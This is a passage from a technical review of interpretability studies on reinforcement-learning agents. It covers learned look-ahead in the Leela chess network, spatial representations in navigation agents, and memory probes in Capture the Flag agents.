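The developers trained this network to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, rather than by rewarding its own moves. Those searches came from self-play games, as in AlphaZero's training. The network is therefore an indirect product of reinforcement learning. It is still a policy in the same sense as the other agents' networks, and it plays well without search. A bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, far above most amateurs.

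### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to one of the solver's moves. They also required the large network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

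These filters make look-ahead easier to find, but they limit the results to difficult, nearly forced lines that the network gets right. They also favour sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.

### One puzzle, square by square

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. To choose the knight move for the right reason, the network has to account for what the rook can do two moves later.

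For activation patching, the researchers needed a second board that was almost identical but had a different best move. They generated small changes automatically, such as adding a pawn. They kept those that cut the large network's probability for the original move below 10% but hardly affected the small network's preference for it. In this puzzle the change is on h6, the same file as h4, so it presumably spoils the mate.

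They then ran the network on the original board and replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. The most important square depended on the layer:

- In an early layer, it was h6, the only square where the two inputs differ.
- In the middle layers, it was h4, where the rook will land on the third move.
- In the late layers, it was g6, because the output uses that square to score the knight move.

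Across the puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the changed square and the targets of the solver's first and third moves averaged 0.55.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

If the network uses the rook's arrival on h4 to choose the knight move, it has to move information from h4 to g6. An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, seems to do this. Patching its output had a much larger average effect than patching any other head's. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

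Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The effect was much larger than that of setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. In most puzzles the effect was weaker, so the network must often rely on other routes as well. In puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, zeroing the other weights together had a larger effect than zeroing this one.

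Other heads may compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square, but only in heads for the type of piece that would land there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move itself. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

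### Decoding the third move

The researchers designed a probe that compares pairs of squares, as L12H12 does. Given the first move's target t₁, it scores every square y as a possible target of the third move:

P(y | t₁) = softmax_y[ (U h_y) · (V h_{t₁}) ]

Here h_y is the set of activations at square y, and U and V are learned matrices with 32 rows each. (The full formula also has a constant.) A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will come from.

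After layer 12, the first probe identified the correct target square in 92% of held-out puzzles. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles on its own. The 92% applies only to puzzles that passed the filters, where the third move is nearly forced and the network finds it. Probing the small network, which fails these puzzles, would show how much of this accuracy depends on the network's ability to solve them.

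A forum post, *evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural*, disputes that these results show an algorithm or a form of reasoning. The network might instead have learned many tactical patterns, for example that a knight sacrifice near the king tends to work if a rook can reach the open file. Such a pattern could also make h4 important and easy to decode. Jenner and colleagues do not describe the exact algorithm and did not test whether the network compares different lines. But both explanations require the network to use information about the rook's future square when it chooses the knight move.

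### Further ahead, and along two lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth. He sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. The knight sacrifice belongs to set 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third lands on another.

Probe accuracy fell as the moves got further away. Cruz gives these results in graphs and describes them as follows:

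| Future move | Decoding its target square | Effect of patching that square |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd (opponent) | High accuracy, but the random network also does fairly well | No significant direct effect |
| 3rd | High accuracy | Strong in set 112, weaker in 123, weakest in 122 |
| 4th (opponent) | Less accurate than for the 5th move | No significant direct effect |
| 5th | Less accurate than for the 3rd move | Strong in set 11223, barely visible in 11233 |
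| 7th | Only slightly better than on the random network | Small |

Accuracy generally rose through the layers and dropped sharply at the last one. The network outputs only the next move, so it may no longer need information about later moves at that layer.

The opponent's moves can be decoded from the network's activations, but no one has shown that the network uses them. It may use them indirectly, or it may need only the solver's own moves when the opponent's replies are nearly forced.

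The effects depend heavily on the puzzle set. L12H12 matters most in set 112, while no single head has a strong effect in sets 122 and 123. A future move of the solver generally has the most influence when the opponent has just captured on the square of the solver's previous move, whether that capture is the second move or the fourth. Cruz concludes that the network applies similar mechanisms at different points in a line, but he found exceptions such as set 12334 and can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

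To study alternative lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Further filtering left only 609 of about four million puzzles. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

This suggests that the network processes the follow-ups in both lines, but not necessarily that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one first move raises that of the other. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines separately, with little information passing between them.

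### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong, to find out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped at an earlier layer.

Their method is a version of the logit lens, which passes the activations of an intermediate layer through the network's own output stage. They set the contributions of all attention heads and feedforward networks after the chosen layer to zero, but kept the steps that rescale the activations. The output stage then gave a probability for every legal move, without the newly trained weights that a probe needs.

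A puzzle is called "forgotten" if the readout from some intermediate layer solves it but the final output doesn't. In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The layers are numbered from 0, and the output follows layer 14.

| Readout | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
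| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.01% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The network's final output favors a quiet queen move that loses. The readouts before layer 12 are weak evidence that the network had found the mate, because they also give substantial probability to a losing queen capture. The capture on f1 already has 45.7% after layer 0, probably because it is a capture. But the layer 12 readout clearly separates the winning capture from the losing one.

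Such cases are fairly common. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played. So the network could follow the winning line once it was given the first move.

### Whether the look-ahead still ran

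The network might have failed these puzzles because its look-ahead broke down. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The network still gave the correct move some probability, so they could measure whether an edit lowered that probability.

The results resembled those for solved puzzles, but the edits had somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Setting the single L12H12 weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the example above, this edit reduced the final probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%.

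The network played the quiet queen move even though information about the follow-up to the capture still raised the capture's probability at the output. The increase was too small to change the move. A wrong move therefore does not prove that a network failed to represent the relevant fact.

Look-ahead only partly explains why intermediate layers favour the correct moves. Sandmann and colleagues selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. After they cut the L12H12 connection, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, it stayed first, perhaps because other heads carried the information or because the network also favoured the move for simpler reasons.

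### A late preference for safe moves

In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is usually forcing. It gives check in 76.9% of cases and is a capture in 77.9%, and 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. The network chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, meaning moves that protect the king and avoid threats.

They measured each layer's preferences using Stockfish's scores for concepts such as king safety. If c(s) is a concept's score in position s, and s_m is the position after move m, the preference of layer ℓ is

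Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability the layer's readout gives to m. This is the average change in the concept if the network picked its move from that readout. Early and middle layers favoured threatening the opponent, while late layers put more weight on protecting their own side.

To test whether this preference caused the failures, they calculated which direction in a layer's activations would most increase the final preference for a concept, then pushed the activations the other way. They computed these directions from ordinary games, not puzzles. The best edit, at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With this edit, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had failed and failed 129 that the original had solved. Edits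 along random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that the preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the edit recovered a solution the network had already found. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so part of the benefit probably comes from making the network more aggressive on puzzles that reward aggression. The edit is also large, at half the average size of the activations.

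Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the network's output on the forgotten puzzles matched its training target. They computed the target by running Leela's self-play search on those puzzles, and on average the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network strongly towards the solution. The preference for safe moves probably works in most games and carries over to unusual positions where it fails.

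### Did the middle layers settle on the solution?

The readout may overstate what the network had computed by an intermediate layer. The activations at layer 12 are inputs to further processing, and reading out a move at that point can make a tentative preference look final. A puzzle also counts as forgotten if just one of many layers happens to rank the correct move first. The readouts are much weaker players than the full network. In a tournament between them, layer 12 was rated 1356 and the full network 2268. A weak player that favors checks and captures will solve some puzzles only because the correct move is a check or a capture.

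The value estimate in the example with the queen also gives reason to doubt that the network had settled on a forced mate. The network put Black's chance of winning at 1.4% before the move, and at 99.8% when given the position after the capture on f1. But the value estimate also depends on the final layer, so the same late shift that changed the move could have lowered the first estimate.

Some of the evidence suggests that the change comes late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, just before that layer's feedforward network. The tests of look-ahead also measured the network's actual output, so their results do not depend on the accuracy of the intermediate readout. They show that the network represents the square of the third move, but not that it had determined that the line wins.

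The patching experiments' slightly changed boards, on which the original first move is no longer best, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the readout from layer 12 favoured that move on the original board but not on the changed one, the network would probably have computed by that layer that the move succeeds. If the readout favoured the move equally on both boards, the middle layers would just favour moves of that kind, and the last layers would be correct to discount them in most games.

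## Self-location and goal direction in navigation agents

The Leela network receives the whole chessboard, and the maze agent that sometimes ignores the cheese receives an image showing both itself and the cheese. An agent that walks through an unfamiliar house sees only its immediate surroundings, or nothing at all, so it has to keep track of where it is. It can therefore also fail by losing track of its position and ending up in the wrong place, even when it is pursuing the right one.

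### Position, heading and the vector to the goal

Suppose the goal is 6 units east and 8 units north of the start, at g = (6, 8). The agent has moved 3 units east and 4 north, so its position is p = (3, 4). The vector that remains is

g − p = (3, 4)

If the goal is 3 units east and 4 units north of the agent, the vector from the agent to the goal has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and points 53° anticlockwise from east. This description is allocentric, meaning it uses the coordinates of the environment. To choose a turn, the agent needs an egocentric description, relative to its own position and heading. If the agent faces north, which is 90° anticlockwise from east, the goal is 90 − 53 = 37° to its right.

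An error in any of these quantities can make the agent miss the goal. If it had not registered its own movement, it would still use the vector (6, 8), which has the right direction but is 10 units long, so it would walk 5 units past the goal. If it faced north but registered its heading as east, it would turn 53° left and walk roughly northwest.

An observer may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has misjudged its position or is pursuing a different goal. Suppose the agent walks from (3, 4) to (0, 8) and stops. It may have been pursuing (0, 8), or it may have been pursuing (6, 8) while registering its own position as (9, 4), because both give the vector (−3, 4). The observer could separate the two cases by sending the agent back to the origin. In the first case it returns to (0, 0). In the second it keeps the same position error and stops at (−6, 0), unless it passes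 a landmark that corrects the error.

An agent can keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. If it moves a distance d_t while facing in direction θ_t, then

p_{t+1} = p_t + d_t (cos θ_t, sin θ_t)

Small errors in distance or heading accumulate, so a navigator that relies on path integration for long usually needs landmarks as well.

### Place cells, head-direction cells and grid cells

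Researchers often describe navigation networks in terms borrowed from the study of rodent brains, which *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* (Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber, 2020) reviews. Place cells fire when the animal is in a particular part of its environment, and a population of them indicates where it is. Head-direction cells fire most when the animal's head points in a particular direction, and a small number of them can track its heading accurately. Grid cells fire at many locations, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) interprets grid cells as a code for path integration.

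A unit in an artificial network, meaning one activation followed over time, is place-like or grid-like if it shows the pattern of a biological place cell or grid cell when researchers plot it against the agent's position. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) reported grid-like units in networks that learned to report their location from their velocity alone. Banino and colleagues also found grid-like units that year. They trained a network directly on path integration and then built a navigation agent that used what it had learned, according to *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023).

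The grid-like units in both studies came from supervised training on self-localization, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error between its position estimate and the correct answer. These results show that grid-like units can help a network estimate its position, but not that an agent rewarded only for reaching goals would develop them.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent by reward alone to navigate to a goal in 3D replicas of real houses. At each step, the agent could move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10° or stop. To succeed, it had to stop within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. It received the goal's position and its own position and heading, all measured from where it started, but had no camera or collision sensor.

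The simulator therefore does the path integration, and the agent only has to subtract p from g. Decoding the agent's position or heading from its activations would show little, because both are in the input. The wall locations are not in the input, and the agent can discover them only by bumping into the walls, so decoding them is the stronger test, for the reasons given in "How probes work and what they can establish".

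The researchers tested the agent in houses it had not trained in. They measured path efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, counting failures as zero.

| Navigator | Reached the goal | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Fixed rule: follow walls, with the better side given | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

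To measure how much the agent depends on memory, the researchers rebuilt its memory at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, it almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until k was about 1,000, and the agent covers 89 metres on average in that many steps. Cutting the memory short also puts the agent in a situation it never met in training, so the exact figure is uncertain. However, agents trained from the start with a limit of 256 observations, the longest the researchers could feasibly train with, also did worse than the agent with unlimited memory.

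The blind agent spends most of its time next to walls, although its reward favours short paths. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that it follows walls because it lacks information about the building's layout. They tested this by training agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. These agents learned almost the shortest possible paths and did not follow walls, but they never reached the goal in any other building. Wall-following therefore seems to be a response to missing information rather than a goal in itself.

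The agent also appears to detect collisions. A linear probe on the 3,072 numbers in its memory identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy on held-out data, and ten of those numbers were enough for 96%. A fair baseline would be higher than the 50% for random guessing that Wijmans and colleagues use, because the last action is part of the network's input and a cylindrical agent cannot hit anything by turning on the spot. A probe on the input could therefore classify every turn correctly. After a forward move, the network has to compare its new position with the previous one, which is available only from its memory. The researchers do not report editing the ten numbers to test whether the agent would turn away when there was no wall.

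### Transplanting a memory

If the agent's memory contains something like a map, another agent should be able to use it. The researchers let one agent walk from a start S to a target T, then copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design, which also had to get from S to T. The second agent had learned by reward to navigate with such memories, and its training did not affect the first agent. Both were tested in houses they had never seen, so the second agent's initial information about the house could come only from the first agent's walk.

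The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. This difference overstates the value of the memory, partly because the second agent attempted only the routes that the first had completed. A better comparison is with two controls, in which the second agent started with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. The first agent's memory gave a path efficiency 13 points higher and a success rate 4 points higher than either control, so the untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one.

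The transplanted memory helped the second agent just as much when it had to go from T back to S. A stored sequence of moves would probably have helped less in that direction than information about the layout. When the researchers also withheld the position and heading readings, the second agent still often completed routes of up to 5 metres.

The second agent saved distance mainly by skipping the first agent's detours. It also crossed some floor that the first agent had not visited. In episodes where the first agent was inefficient, the second agent's path to T averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. That is little more than one forward step, so the evidence for shortcuts through unexplored space is fairly modest. On the way back to S, the average was 0.55 metres.

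The second agent is in effect a very large probe. Its success shows that the first agent's memory contains useful information about the house, but not that the first agent uses it as the second agent does. There is better evidence that the first agent depends on its memory, since it performs worse when researchers shorten that memory.

### Walls, past positions and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a multilayer network to decode the agent's final memory into a floor plan of where an agent could walk. The plan covered only the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true floor by the total area that either covered. The average score was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network.

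Some of the plans correctly included places the agent had not visited. For example, after the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. The decoder may have supplied the second wall itself, because it had learned what houses look like. The researchers acknowledge that the decoder needed this general knowledge as well as the agent's memory.

The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. A decoder did slightly worse on the trained agent's memory than on an untrained network's by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better by average accuracy over the two kinds of area (61.8% against 53.1%). These agents navigate well, and an agent that can see walls has less need to remember them, so a poor floor plan does not mean that they fail to register walls.

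Another decoder estimated where the blind agent had been k steps earlier. If s_t is the agent's position at step t and ŝ is the estimate, the relative error is

‖ŝ_{t−k} − s_{t−k}‖ / ‖s_{t−k} − s_t‖

A decoder that always gave the agent's current position would have a relative error of 1. The actual decoder had a relative error of 0.55, or about 1 metre, for positions 100 steps back. When the researchers gave it the memory from a different walk, the error was 1.0, or 3.2 metres.

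The decoder was less accurate for excursions, which Wijmans and colleagues define as parts of a path that roughly form a loop. They marked excursions by hand in 216 episodes. The average excursion lasted 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres. They conclude that the agent forgets excursions and retains what matters for reaching its goal.

The second agent's tendency to skip detours is consistent with forgetting, but it would also skip them if the memory contained a good map that included them. The decoder's errors are also ambiguous, because an uncertain decoder will tend to predict steady progress, which is most wrong when the path loops. If the agent does forget detours, it could fail when later asked to return to a room it visited on one, even though it can still move and still pursues its goal.

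The decoder could predict the agent's position about 10 steps ahead. Further ahead, it made large errors when the agent was about to turn back. The researchers point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not knowingly enter a dead end. The errors suggest that the agent enters dead ends because it has not registered the obstacle, rather than because it is trying to go somewhere else.

### Agents trained to report their position

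Unlike the blind agent, the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) have to work out their own position. They play ForageWorld, a version of Craftax with an arena of 96 by 96 squares, of which an agent sees only 9 by 11 at a time. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns the most reward when its health, food, water and energy are all above half. Its recurrent memory has 512 units. After exploring a new arena, trained agents return to food patches by fairly direct routes.

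In some experiments, the network was also trained to output its position relative to the start, using a squared-error loss. The researchers then fitted a linear decoder to the memory to predict the displacement between the agent's current position and its position some steps earlier or later. They fitted it on the first 75% of each episode, tested it on the rest, and compared its error with a baseline derived from the average displacement. Because both parts of an episode take place in the same arena, the decoder could also benefit from recognizing surroundings, such as a particular lake. A baseline decoder fitted to the observations would show how much this helps.

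An agent trained to report its position can be expected to hold it in memory, so the agents trained only on reward are more informative. They did worse than the others in large arenas but not in small ones, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute this to the agents' inability to predict where they were. This suggests that reward alone did not produce a good record of position over long distances, and that having one helped. The evidence that the policy uses the record is indirect, because training to report position may have improved the network in other ways.

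The agents also occasionally returned to their starting point. The researchers suggest that an agent may do this to reorient itself, though an observer might count the starting point among its goals.

### An unmarked goal or a visible cue

Agents can also work out their position from what they see. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2022) places a feedforward agent with a 240° view in a square room whose walls have different colours. In one task, the goal is a fixed, unmarked place. In the other, a red cylinder marks the goal, and the cylinder and goal move together to a new place every ten trials.

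The researchers provided two sets of actions. With compass actions, the agent steps in one of six fixed directions or turns to face one of them. With steering actions, it steps forward or turns 60° to the left or right. Agents with both sets came to prefer compass actions for the unmarked goal and steering actions for the cylinder. If the goal is always at (6, 8), the best compass move depends only on where the agent is. If the agent can see the cylinder, it can steer towards it without working out where either is in the room.

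They then trained agents with only one set of actions and examined the 50 units in the network's last hidden layer. They called a unit place-like if it was active in the same limited area of the room whichever way the agent faced. A vector-like unit responded when the cylinder was at a particular distance and angle from the agent.

| Task | Compass actions | Steering actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, unmarked goal | Place-like units | No place-like units |
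| Visible cylinder | Few place-like units, some vector-like units | Mostly vector-like units |

Agents with steering actions had no place-like units, but they learned to find the unmarked goal about as quickly as agents with compass actions. Their activations may still have encoded their position. If each unit responds to a place only when the agent faces a certain way, no unit counts as place-like, but a probe on all 50 units could decode the position.

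The agents found the goal less often from new starting points, and the disadvantage grew with the size of the room. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suspect that these agents had memorized moves for particular views. If so, an agent that fails to find the goal from a new starting point lacks a general way to relate what it sees to the goal's location, and its failure is not evidence that it has a different goal.

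The researchers added noise to the units during play to test whether the agent needs them. For the unmarked goal with compass actions, disrupting place-like units, individually or as a group, impaired performance most. For the cylinder, disrupting a single unit of any type was catastrophic, so vector-like units mattered no more than the others. Adding noise can show that an agent needs a unit, but not what information the unit supplies. Patching in activations from another location could test that.

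The place-like units' preferred locations also clustered around the goal, as they do in some animals. Successful trials end there, so the agent probably gets more experience of that area, which could explain the clustering even if the units don't represent the goal. The clustering was also slight. The distribution of preferred locations had an entropy of 9.035 bits, compared with 9.288 for a perfectly even spread over the map's 625 squares. An even spread over about 525 squares would have the same entropy.

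### The water maze

Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a standard rodent test in which a mouse swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform below the surface. Their agent has a small recurrent memory and a field of view of about 57°, much narrower than that of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agent. In the version they studied most, the only landmark is a poster on the north wall. The poster is often out of sight, so an efficient agent has to remember its own position and the direction it is facing.

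They scored each unit separately on how strongly its activity was concentrated in particular areas and how consistently it depended on heading. For the heading score, they drew an arrow in each direction, with its length set by how far the unit's activity in that direction exceeded its average, and took the mean of the arrows. Arrows in opposite directions cancel, so the mean is long only if the unit prefers one direction. They did the same for activity below the average.

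Agents with higher decoding scores went straight to the platform more often, and the correlation was stronger for heading than for location. The platform is always in the southeast corner, so an agent that can reliably head southeast may not need its exact position. Training agents to identify the wall they were facing, or the quarter of the pool they were in, raised their decoding scores and improved their final performance.

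These correlations are weak evidence that the agents navigate by such units, because Liu and Borisyuk did not alter any of the units. The location scores also depend on the agent's habits, since the researchers recorded activity along the routes it chose. If an agent swims in circles, the map of a unit's activity may look circular whatever the unit responds to. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng avoided this problem by placing their agent at every point of a grid.

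In another version of the water maze, the wall colours are symmetrical, so two opposite corners look the same. The agents swim to one of these corners and, if the platform is not there, continue to the other. Their first choice is wrong about half the time because nothing they observe at the start distinguishes the two corners. Researchers do not need a probe to explain these errors.

### When the image and the goal vector disagree

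*A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2026) gave a feedforward agent an image of the room and a goal vector, which consisted of the distance to an unmarked goal, the goal's allocentric direction and the agent's heading. Either input was enough to find the goal.

Some agents had both signals, the image and the vector, throughout training. For others, the researchers switched one signal off for 10 trials in every 30. Agents trained with these interruptions learned to navigate almost perfectly with either signal alone. Agents trained without them reached the goal in about 56% of test trials with the image alone and 39% with the vector alone.

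The second group suggests that agents don't necessarily use the inputs they receive. At every step, these agents received a vector giving the exact distance and direction of the goal, yet they usually could not find the goal from that vector alone. Part of the drop in performance may have occurred because they were not used to missing a signal. But when the researchers added large errors to the vector during training, the agents' performance with the vector alone fell to that of a network with random weights, which suggests they had learned to ignore it.

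In the conflict trials, the researchers rotated the goal vector of an agent trained with interruptions but left the image unchanged. In the earlier example, the correct vector at (3, 4) is (3, 4). Rotating it by 90° anticlockwise gives (−4, 3), which would be correct at (10, 5). If the agent's place-like units depend on the vector, those that normally respond at (10, 5) should respond when the agent is at (3, 4).

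When the vector was the only input, the preferred locations of place-like units rotated around the goal by almost exactly the same angle as the vector, and the agent's success rate fell rapidly as the angle increased. When the agent also received the image, many preferred locations moved much less and some did not move at all. The agent then reached the goal more often than chance, although it had never encountered a conflict between the image and the vector in training.

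The units and the behaviour changed together, so the agent seems to miss the goal because it has the wrong information about where it is relative to the goal. But these units may represent the goal vector rather than the agent's position. The goal never moves, so every position corresponds to exactly one goal vector, and a unit that responds to "goal 5 units away, 53° from east" will look as if it responds to a place. Researchers could separate the two by moving the goal and updating the vector. A unit that represents position would keep its preferred location, while the preferred location of a unit that represents the goal vector would shift with the goal.

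The researchers also disrupted equal numbers of units of different types. Disrupting place-like units reduced the agent's success most, as in their 2022 study. The agent therefore relies on these units, whichever of the two quantities they represent.

### Do spatial units serve navigation?

Units can also track an agent's position without helping it navigate. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) question the importance of spatial cell types in general, on the grounds that such cells may appear in any sufficiently complex system and that a system may not need them.

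Other models support the first objection. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and Derdikman (2026) trained a recurrent network only to predict its next sensory observation from its own motion and incomplete earlier observations. Place-like and grid-like units emerged, although this objective does not reward reaching a goal. *Time Makes Space* (2024) reports place-like units in networks that encode continuous streams of sensory experience. With typical settings, about 10% of the hidden units were active, and about 80% of those had a spatial information score above 5, compared with an average of 0.29 for the network's inputs.

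Such units may still be useful to these networks, because predicting what will come into view requires information about location. But if networks without a goal also have these units, finding them in an agent is little evidence that the agent uses them to reach a goal.

The evidence on the second objection is divided. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) examined networks trained to report their location and found that the units with the strongest connections to the output tended to be less spatially selective, so the units most like place cells did not contribute most directly to the answer. But in the agents of Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, disrupting the place-like units did the most harm. Their agents with steering actions found the same unmarked goal without any place-like units, so a network can evidently come to depend on such units during training even though the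 task does not require them.

A test of navigation should therefore not depend on whether individual units look spatial. The memory transplant does not, because it measures whether the whole memory helps another agent navigate. Unlike the trained agent's memory, the untrained network's memory did not help, so carrying a record of movement through a recurrent network is not enough.

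## Facts the agent can no longer see

Like the blind navigators, players of a team game need memory, because much of the match happens out of their sight. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena and probed the agents' memory for facts about the match.

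Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. Players can tag an opponent to send them back to base. A tagged opponent drops any flag they were carrying, and the flag becomes "stray". The map changes from match to match. The agent receives 84 by 84 pixel images from its own viewpoint. Its recurrent memory has one part that updates at every step and another that updates more slowly.

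### Forty questions about a match

The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?" They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 questions. For each question, they fitted a linear probe to the recurrent state, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested it on held-out episodes. They say the agent knows an answer if the probe predicts it with "sufficient accuracy", but give no numerical threshold.

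The researchers scored the probes by how often a probe's output was higher for a random "yes" situation than for a random "no" situation, so guessing gives 50%. The probe for whether both flags were stray scored 91% on the main agent and 70% on a comparison agent. The comparison agent had a simpler memory, played only against copies of itself and learned from the game's standard points. The main agent trained in a population of 30, whose rewards for events such as picking up a flag changed during training. The gap could come from any of these differences. The researchers also probed an untrained copy of the main agent's network.

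The game shows the status of the flags on screen, so a probe on the current image might answer some of the questions without memory. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report this baseline. Questions about the recent past are a better test of memory, but 20 frames last at most about 1.3 seconds, and the current image often contains clues about what just happened.

One way to exclude such clues is to hold the current observation fixed. *ALER* (2026) probed a memory agent that encounters one cue after another in a maze of corridors. A separate probe was fitted for each value of the current cue, so the current cue could not help predict the previous one. The probes on the recurrent state still predicted the previous cue with an average balanced accuracy of 0.99.

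As the agent learned to play Capture the Flag, facts about its own base became decodable first, then facts about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate's situation. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that this knowledge emerged purely through reinforcement learning. However, they also trained the network to predict rewards, which depended on events such as a teammate picking up a flag. This training therefore encouraged the network to encode such events more directly than training it to win the match did.

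### Neurons that follow the flag

The researchers also looked for single neurons that encoded one of these facts. They called a neuron "distinctly selective" if a threshold on its activation identified the fact correctly at more than 97% of steps in 100 matches. The main agent had four such neurons and the comparison agent had two. One was active when the agent's teammate held a flag. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an article that accompanied the study's publication in *Science*, also describes a neuron that activates when opponents take the agent's own flag.

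Whether the teammate held a flag could be decoded from many neurons together after 45,000 games, and a single neuron represented it by about 200,000. But 97% accuracy is a weak standard if the teammate rarely held a flag, because always answering "no" would be nearly as accurate.

Some of these neurons may depend more on on-screen information than on memory. The researchers measured which pixels most affected one neuron that indicated whether an opponent held the flag. At first, the neuron was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. After a player tagged that opponent and the flag returned to base, the neuron was most sensitive to the on-screen information.

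The researchers do not report changing any of these neurons during play. Midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate who was carrying a flag. Activating the teammate neuron when nobody held a flag would have tested whether it made them follow a teammate.

### A hidden automaton

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) describes tasks designed so that the relevant fact never appears in the observation. Each task uses an automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed rules for moving between them as it reads symbols.

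The simplest example has two states, "even" and "odd", which show whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The machine starts at "even", so the symbols 1, 0, 1, 1 take it to odd, odd, even and odd. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the episode ends at "even" and 0 otherwise.

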